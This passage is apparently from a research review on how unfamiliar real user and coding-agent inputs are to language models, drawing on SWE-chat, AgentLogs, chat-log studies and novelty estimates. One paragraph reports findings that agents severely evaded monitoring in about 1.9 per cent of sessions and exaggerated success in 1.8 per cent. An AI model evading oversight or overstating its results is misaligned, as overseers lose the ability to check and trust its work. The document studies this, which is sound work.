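Even an ordinary eight-hour job, such as building an online shop, usually involves a long series of files, tests and partial results, so the model may read a lot of text that exists nowhere else.

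### SWE-chat

The Codex study contains no text that an outsider could score for novelty. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) publishes the sessions themselves. The Stanford researchers collected them from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records each agent session and stores the record with the resulting code in the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. Anyone can read the records if the repository is public on the code-hosting site GitHub.

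The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories. It contains more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls, along with their results. If each call returned one result, people wrote only about one in ten of the new inputs to the model. The rest were tool results, which a chat log would not have included.

The tool calls show where those inputs came from:

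| Tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| Shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), including version control | 46.0% |
| Editing or writing files | 16.3% |
| Reading files | 14.7% |
| Searching the text of files | 7.7% |
| Managing tasks and other agents | 5.7% |
| Searching the web or fetching web pages | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 9.3% |

The agents rarely used their dedicated web tools, so most of the text came from the developer's own project and computer. But the projects are public, so a pretraining corpus may already contain older versions of their code.

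Baumann and colleagues also had a model label each prompt by intent. The most common specific intent was understanding existing code, at 18.2 per cent. Version control accounted for 12.6 per cent, and creating new code and debugging for 12.1 per cent each. A further 31.5 per cent fell under "other".

The model saw each prompt without the conversation around it, so it could not classify a message such as "yes, the second one". That 31.5 per cent is therefore not a measure of unusual requests. The labels are also fairly rough. In a check of 100 prompts, the model's label matched the agreed human label on 76.

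In a second analysis, Baumann and colleagues removed code blocks, duplicates and very short or long prompts, then grouped the remaining English prompts by embedding. They used HDBSCAN, which, unlike k-means, can leave a prompt out of every cluster. It found 20 clusters and left 52.4 per cent of prompts outside them.

Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign of how diverse the prompts are. But they set the minimum cluster size at 520 prompts, or about 0.8 per cent of those analysed, so a question that 300 people had asked in nearly the same words could not have formed its own cluster.

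### Who and what SWE-chat leaves out

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their sessions. The data cover only public repositories, not companies' private code. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16 per cent came from Entire's own repository. That repository supplied 61 per cent of the prompts in a cluster about version-control records, which are central to Entire's product.

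Sessions are also missing if the developer threw away everything the agent did, because Entire never adds them to the public record. This makes agents look more successful than they are. It could also make unusual projects look rarer than they are, if agents fail on them more often, but nobody has measured this.

The sample is also changing quickly. Between the April and September releases, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 per cent. The share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44 to 59 per cent. Part of that increase may be due to better agents, but part may also be due to different developers and projects joining the sample.

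SWE-chat is more useful than the usage studies for the dispute over how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, because it records both what the model read and what it did. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI research group Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8 per cent. A researcher could score the inputs for novelty and check whether those sessions scored higher than the rest. But long and difficult sessions might have both more novel text and more opportunities for bad behaviour, so the comparison would need to match sessions by length and difficulty.

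### SpecStory and AgentLogs

SWE-chat mostly covers agents that developers run from a command line. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's earlier release with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents as text files. The SpecStory files came from public GitHub repositories. The combined set has 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, and about 60 per cent took place inside code editors such as Cursor. The SpecStory sessions go back to September 2024, before Entire's public launch in February 2026.

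Tang and colleagues looked for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 well-supported cases. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 49 per cent of command-line cases and 32 per cent of editor cases. Faulty code was involved in 8 per cent of command-line cases and 23 per cent of editor cases. The developers, agents and dates also differ between the two groups, so the type of tool may not explain these gaps. But the gaps are too large for a sample of command-line sessions to represent coding agents in general.

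In 44 per cent of the study's cases where the agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left out something important. For instance, one developer asked for "pagination" and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. Both are standard designs with many examples online, but the model still had to guess which one this developer meant.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of SWE-chat's biases with a much larger log, collected from the public records of agents that run on GitHub's servers. Developers did not have to install anything or opt in, and the log includes runs that failed or whose code nobody used. It covers 40,565 public repositories from May 2025 to September 2026, with prompts, tool calls and results.

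AgentLogs has 635,886 sessions, but each is a single run of the agent, which is closer to one prompt in SWE-chat than to a whole conversation. It has 2.8 times as many runs as SWE-chat has prompts. Its agents are much less varied than SWE-chat's, since GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8 per cent of the runs. All the repositories have at least 10 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they are probably more likely than obscure ones to appear in a pretraining corpus.

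Some patterns in AgentLogs come from how GitHub recorded the work. Over two weeks in late 2025, code review requests made up 35,080 of 54,299 sessions, but they were rare before and after. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded these reviews as agent sessions. Software can also start a session without anyone typing a request, for example after an automated test fails.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which examines 7,581 sets of code changes proposed by the same agent, finds that developers often assign it the same problem several times to explore different solutions. Treating these attempts as independent would overstate how much evidence the log contains, but comparing them could show how much an agent's inputs vary when the task stays the same.

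### Agents outside coding

There is much less evidence about agents that do other kinds of work. Johnston and colleagues describe two studies of Perplexity products. In the first, people used Perplexity's browser agent for many purposes, including learning, shopping, travel and job searches. The second compared Perplexity's search product with Computer, a more autonomous agent, on matched tasks. Computer did more of the work itself, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it.

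These findings describe what people delegate, but scoring novelty would require the pages the agent read, the forms it filled in and the messages it received. SWE-chat, the SpecStory exports and AgentLogs all record coding agents in public repositories. None covers browser agents, or the personal agents that companies released in autumn 2026 to act through people's email and other accounts.

Agents working on private company code are also missing from these public logs. The studies of GitHub Copilot and Codex include people at work but publish only statistics. TraceLab releases session-level data, but its researchers replaced the prompts and tool results with their lengths.

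The inputs of browser and personal agents could be more or less familiar to the model than those of coding agents. Pretraining corpora consist mostly of text like public web pages, so even a new page is a familiar kind of text. But a family's emails about moving house have probably never been public, and an agent may have to read dozens of them to answer a one-line request.

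## What the task mixes show about how unusual real use is

Writing, finding information and coding rank near the top of almost every sample, although the order depends on the product. In 2025, writing, finding information and practical guidance together made up nearly 80 per cent of consumer ChatGPT use.

*WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, finds a similar concentration without a fixed list of categories. It plots the embedding of each conversation as a point on a map, where the English conversations fall roughly into regions for coding, writing help, stories and maths questions. The researchers identified these four regions by searching for words such as "python" and "email" and seeing where the results appeared, so the map is only a rough guide. Each public log also has its own outlying clusters, such as chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

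The same tasks also recur over time. Almost every task in Anthropic's February 2026 sample of Claude use had appeared in an earlier one. Individuals repeat themselves too. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each Bing Copilot user's active days into quarters and found that the number of different intents and subjects fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent between the first quarter and the last, as people settled into the uses they preferred. On WildChat, however, the range widened slightly for all but the most active users.

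If most requests belong to a few kinds that people have written about online for decades, the average novelty of real inputs should be low. But this argument assumes that what is common among users is also common in the pretraining corpus.

### Requests compared with the web

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining data with real use directly, but only by category. People labelled the purpose of the largest websites in C4, a public pretraining corpus built from a 2019 web crawl, and GPT-4o sorted 1,000 WildChat conversations by the kind of service the user wanted.

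News sites supplied nearly 40 per cent of the tokens from C4's largest websites, but fewer than 1 per cent of the conversations were about news. In more than 30 per cent of the conversations, users asked for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poetry, which those websites rarely contain.

The news figure overstates the mismatch, because the largest websites carry an unusually large share of news. For C4 as a whole, Longpre and colleagues estimate that news sites hold about 11.5 per cent of tokens, blogs 23 per cent, and the websites of organisations and individuals almost half. Some of those blogs will contain fiction. A small share of a corpus can also be a lot of text, since 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, the length of several thousand novels. Longpre and colleagues add that a model may use what it learned from news articles to answer questions that are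 not about news.

The mismatch doesn't make a request for a story unusual, but it means a task's popularity is a poor guide to how much similar text the corpus contains. The clearest gap is in sexual role-play, which made up 12 per cent of the WildChat conversations. Fewer than 1 per cent of C4's largest websites had sensitive content, and developers have deliberately made explicit text scarce in training by filtering some of it out of C4 and similar corpora. WildChat probably exaggerates the demand, since it was free and anonymous.

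### What the categories leave over

The category lists also leave some prompts unclassified. About 8 per cent of the prompts in Microsoft's study were ambiguous or "other", and more than half of the English prompts in SWE-chat's cluster analysis did not fit into any cluster. The lists are therefore incomplete, but the unclassified prompts could be familiar kinds of request, new kinds or just badly worded.

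The samples also differ most on small categories. *How2Everything* (2026), which uses how-to procedures from the web to test models, sorted the two public logs by the scheme OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Data analysis made up 0.4 per cent of conversations on ChatGPT, 1.9 per cent in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.2 per cent in WildChat-4.8M. Scripts may account for some of the difference. Even if the samples all show that writing is common, they don't provide a reliable figure for an uncommon task.

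An early attempt to describe requests without a fixed list of categories found far more variety. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had uploaded with a browser extension. They split about 51,000 conversations into 94,145 pieces and had GPT-4 describe the task in each in its own words. This produced 13,783 task types, from editing emails to analysing dreams. Many were different names for the same thing, such as "cooking tips" and "cooking advice", so the researchers merged similar types before calculating shares. After merging, writing made up 21.3 per cent and coding 19.9 per cent.

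Ouyang and colleagues compared ShareGPT with 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face to see whether research on language models matched what people asked for. More than two thirds of the datasets were for answering questions or classifying text, while users nearly always wanted the model to write something freely. Requests for advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation, which researchers had largely neglected, together made up about 23 per cent of ShareGPT.

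That gap in 2023 was between what people used models for and what researchers studied. The web had plenty of advice columns and travel plans long before anyone made a benchmark from them, so a task can be missing from every research dataset and still be very common in a model's training data.

### One request at four levels of detail

Suppose someone types: "My brother is retiring from the lifeboat crew in Whitby. Write a funny speech that mentions the cow he rescued." How familiar this request is depends on how many of its details we try to match in other requests.

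| Level of detail | Description of the request | Likely matches in a large web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Writing | Millions |
| Task | A funny retirement speech | Many speeches, and guides to writing them |
| Task with its particulars | A retirement speech for a lifeboat volunteer who rescued a cow | Perhaps none |
| Exact wording | The full request | Almost certainly none |

A usage study classifies requests at the first or second level, so it would count this one as writing, or perhaps as a speech, and leave out the lifeboat and the cow. Someone who argues that real use is familiar and someone who argues that it is full of new situations could both be right about this request.

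The same thing happens with measures of wording. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) defines the n-novelty of a text as the share of its runs of n consecutive tokens that never occur in the corpus. If we treat each word as one token, the speech request has 20 tokens. They all occur somewhere on the web, so its 1-novelty is 0. Of its 16 runs of five words, "My brother is retiring from" probably occurs and "mentions the cow he rescued" probably doesn't. Its only run of 20 words is the whole request, which almost certainly doesn't occur, so its 20-novelty is almost certainly 1. Novelty never falls as n grows, because a corpus that contains a long run also contains every shorter run inside it.

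A study can therefore report almost any rate of novelty by choosing n. The paper suggests that text can be no more novel in meaning than in wording, since repeated words normally repeat an idea too. This is usually right, but it fails when familiar words have a private meaning, as with the company that calls its payroll system "Falcon". *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* points out that measures of wording also count a paraphrase as new.

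The exact wording of ordinary human writing seems to be mostly new. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) took short stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. They searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 for exact matches of at least 50 characters. In each group, at least half of the texts had no match. Prompts differ from stories and reviews, but most prompts of any length would probably give the same result.

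Aerni and colleagues also searched web text for passages from the models' answers, though not the users' prompts, in 58,164 WildChat conversations and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Rates of copying were similar to those in their main experiments, where between 7 and 15 per cent of a model's text consisted of runs of text also found on the web. No published study appears to have run this search on the prompts. The same web text would work well for that search because it predates both logs and so can't contain copies of the conversations.

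The level of detail also affects the dispute about risk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write that people already use models in situations absent from the training data. This is plainly true of exact wording, and a model that behaved well only on wording it had seen would have failed constantly by now. It is much less clear how often people put models in new kinds of situations, such as giving an agent powers that no earlier system had. Years of good behaviour on reworded requests for speeches provide little evidence about how a model would behave in those situations.

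### Estimating what a log has not yet seen

A researcher can use a log to estimate how much it has missed. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Sort the n items in the log into types, and let N₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The chance that the next item belongs to a type the log doesn't yet contain is about

N₁ / n

We can see why by removing one item from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type is missing from the rest of the log only if that type occurred once. Repeating this for all n items gives a new type N₁ times.

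The argument can be made exact. If type i makes up a share p_i of the traffic, the chance that n − 1 items all miss it and the next item belongs to it is p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). The chance that the next item is of any unseen type is therefore

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The expected number of types seen exactly once in n items is n times this sum. N₁/n is therefore correct on average for a log of n − 1 items, and in a large log the difference between n − 1 and n is negligible.

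In an invented log of 1,000 prompts, one person's template appears 60 times, "hi" appears 40 times, another 40 texts appear twice each, and the remaining 820 texts appear once. If every distinct text is a type, the estimated chance that the next prompt is a text not in the log is 820/1,000, or 82 per cent. If the same prompts are instead sorted into 25 topics, and only one topic, beekeeping, has a single prompt, the estimated chance that the next prompt is on a new topic is 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Both figures are correct for the same log. The second is less precise because it depends on a single prompt, and another sample of 1,000 could easily have had no single-prompt topics, or three.

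Real logs allow rough versions of both calculations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by about 20 per cent in an average month, so there were about 80 distinct texts for every 100 prompts. The study doesn't report how many texts occurred only once, but they can't account for more than about 80 per cent of prompts. Their share would be lowest if every repeated text occurred exactly twice, in which case 40 per cent of prompts would be in pairs and 60 per cent would occur once. The Good–Turing estimate for distinct texts is therefore between about 60 and 80 per cent.

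Ouyang and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than 13,783 task types occurred only once, so the chance that the next ShareGPT sample brings a new type is below 13,783/94,145, or about 15 per cent. The chance is probably much lower, because many types occurred more than once and others were synonyms. But pieces of the same conversation tend to share a type, which makes new types look rarer than they would be among new conversations.

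The estimate assumes that the items are independent, but many duplicates on Arena come from one person submitting the same prompt several times in a day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that only 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or about 9 per cent including near-identical prompts. Repeats across months are therefore much rarer than repeats within a month. If a log has user identifiers, it is better to leave out one person at a time and check how many of that person's types nobody else used.

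Like Arena's figure for "fresh" prompts, the estimate measures novelty relative to the log, not the pretraining corpus. It gives the share of traffic that belongs to types for which the log has no novelty score. That share is negligible when types are topics but could be substantial when they are detailed tasks. Scores from the log may therefore leave out many of the requests that are hardest to match.

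### Why published summaries are not enough

Companies' usage studies can't supply N₁, the number of tasks that occur only once, because their privacy rules remove the rare tasks that the estimate needs. In a sample of one million conversations, for example, a provider might withhold 60,000 because each belongs to a task with too few conversations. The published summary would be the same whether these were 6,000 tasks with ten conversations each, which would make both N₁ and the estimate 0, or 60,000 tasks with one conversation each, which would make the estimate 6 per cent.

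Someone who counted only the published tasks would find none that occurred once and wrongly conclude that the sample had missed nothing. If the provider reports the total it withheld, 6 per cent is at least an upper limit. But that limit no longer holds when the software merges rare requests into larger clusters, as Clio usually does.

A fixed list causes a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's classifier assigns every ChatGPT message to one of a few dozen topics, each of which occurs many thousands of times in a large sample. The design of the list therefore makes N₁ zero, whatever people asked. A provider could avoid both problems by having a model describe each task in free text, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and publishing only the number of descriptions that occurred once.

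### Bounds for traffic that nobody outside can see

The Good–Turing estimate applies to the next item from the same source, so it doesn't cover traffic that could never have entered the log, such as a company's private coding agents.

Let π be the share of all inputs that is unobserved, and r the share of observed inputs that count as novel. The observed part contributes r(1 − π) to the overall rate. The unobserved part contributes nothing if all of it is familiar, and π if all of it is novel. The true rate N must therefore lie in the range

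r(1 − π) ≤ N ≤ r(1 − π) + π

The distance between the two limits is exactly π, and collecting more of the observed traffic does nothing to reduce it.

The June 2026 figures for organisations from Johnston and colleagues provide two possible values of π: Codex's 17.3 per cent share of users and its 63.3 per cent share of output tokens. Suppose that researchers could score all the ChatGPT inputs and none of the Codex inputs, and that 10 per cent of the ChatGPT inputs were novel:

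| Basis for the unobserved share | π | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.173 | 8% | 26% |
| Output tokens | 0.633 | 4% | 67% |

In the first row, a large majority of inputs must be familiar. In the second, inputs could be nearly all familiar or mostly novel. If 10 per cent of observed inputs are novel and less than 44 per cent of traffic is missing (π < 0.44), most inputs are familiar even if every missing input is novel.

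However, neither figure measures the share of inputs. The first counts people, so someone who used Codex once in four weeks counts as much as someone who used it all day. The second counts the models' output, whereas novelty concerns their input. Codex's share of input tokens could be even higher, but it could be lower if each piece of text were counted only once. The calculation also treats ChatGPT traffic as observed, which is generous because outsiders can't score that traffic either.

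Even partial evidence about the missing traffic would narrow the range. If public records of coding agents made it reasonable to believe that between 5 and 50 per cent of Codex inputs were novel, the second row would become 7 to 35 per cent. That range would still be wide, but it would rule out most inputs being novel. However, public repositories may be more familiar to a model than private ones, so the 50 per cent upper figure would need some evidence from private code.

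### Old conversations

The best-known chat logs began in 2023, when models were weaker and most users were new to them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* tested how quickly prompts changed in WildChat's first release. The researchers sorted the English opening prompts by date into twelve periods and compared later prompts with earlier ones. Their main measure, MAUVE, uses embeddings to score the overlap between two collections of text, from near 0 for very different collections to 1 for identical ones. Scores averaged 0.54, compared with 0.96 for prompts drawn at random from the whole log, and they fell as the gap in time grew.

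The researchers also read 30 pairs of typical earlier and later prompts. The later ones tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. But their published example of a later prompt asks for Midjourney image descriptions and closely resembles WildChat's best-known template. Some of the measured change may therefore come from a few popular templates, which the study doesn't mention removing.

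A second measure in the same study showed much less change. The researchers fine-tuned models on earlier prompts and calculated the perplexity of later ones, which was close to that of random samples. They suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that the later prompts were unsurprising. If so, people's requests had changed a good deal without becoming much less familiar to a model. Perplexity is an average, though, so a few very strange prompts might not show up in it.

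Models fine-tuned on earlier prompts gave modestly worse answers than models whose training data ran up to the later date. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the models trained on earlier prompts lost 44 per cent, won 37 per cent and tied the rest.

Changes in who uses a service can matter more than changes in users' habits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian rose from 1 per cent of Chatbot Arena prompts in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected at the beginning of that period, so its novelty scores largely exclude these later users.

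Old chats can still be useful for studying new models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new replies to WildChat conversations, and used the results to predict how often each model would misbehave on real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were on average within a factor of three of the real ones. Across the GPT-5 series, the method picked the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper calls WildChat a "loose but useful proxy". A threefold error is tolerable for spotting a common fault, but it could turn a true rate of 10 per cent into an estimate of about 3 or 30 per cent. The paper warns that agents would need a separate test.

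### Logs that became training data

A second timing problem with public logs is that a developer may have already used a log for training before a researcher treats it as a sample of deployment. Google's report on its open model *Gemma 2* (2024) states that the fine-tuning data included the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not the answers. Vicuna, the model behind nearly half of that log's conversations, was itself trained on users' chats from ShareGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues note.

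WildChat has been used in the same way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI used heavily filtered WildChat prompts as opening messages when it trained Beam, an open model released in November 2026. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to 32 turns. To stop templates from dominating, the developers kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. These conversations supplied about a quarter of the fine-tuning tokens for one of the models later combined into Beam. The report describes WildChat as representative of real-world use, which is hard to reconcile with the comparisons to Bing Copilot and ChatGPT.

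The effect on a novelty study depends on which data it searches. A study that searches only the pretraining corpus could score a WildChat prompt as novel even though Beam was fine-tuned on it. A study that searches all the training data would find such prompts, but would then underestimate how much of new traffic is novel. For example, if 30 per cent of a log's prompts were in the fine-tuning data and 10 per cent of the rest are novel, the log would show a novelty rate of 7 per cent, while a fresh sample of the same kind of traffic would show about 10 per cent.

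Training on a log spoils the measurement, but it also brings the training data closer to real use, because new users ask for similar things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the fine-tuning data came from Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copy with no Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5 per cent of comparisons. The copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the gain was specific to the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write.

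A developer that trains on its own users' messages can keep narrowing the gap, at least for uses that already exist. Outsiders need conversations newer than the model's training data to measure the gap that remains. WildChat has none new enough to test Beam, because its public prompts stop in the summer of 2025 and Beam's developers used prompts from right up to that point.
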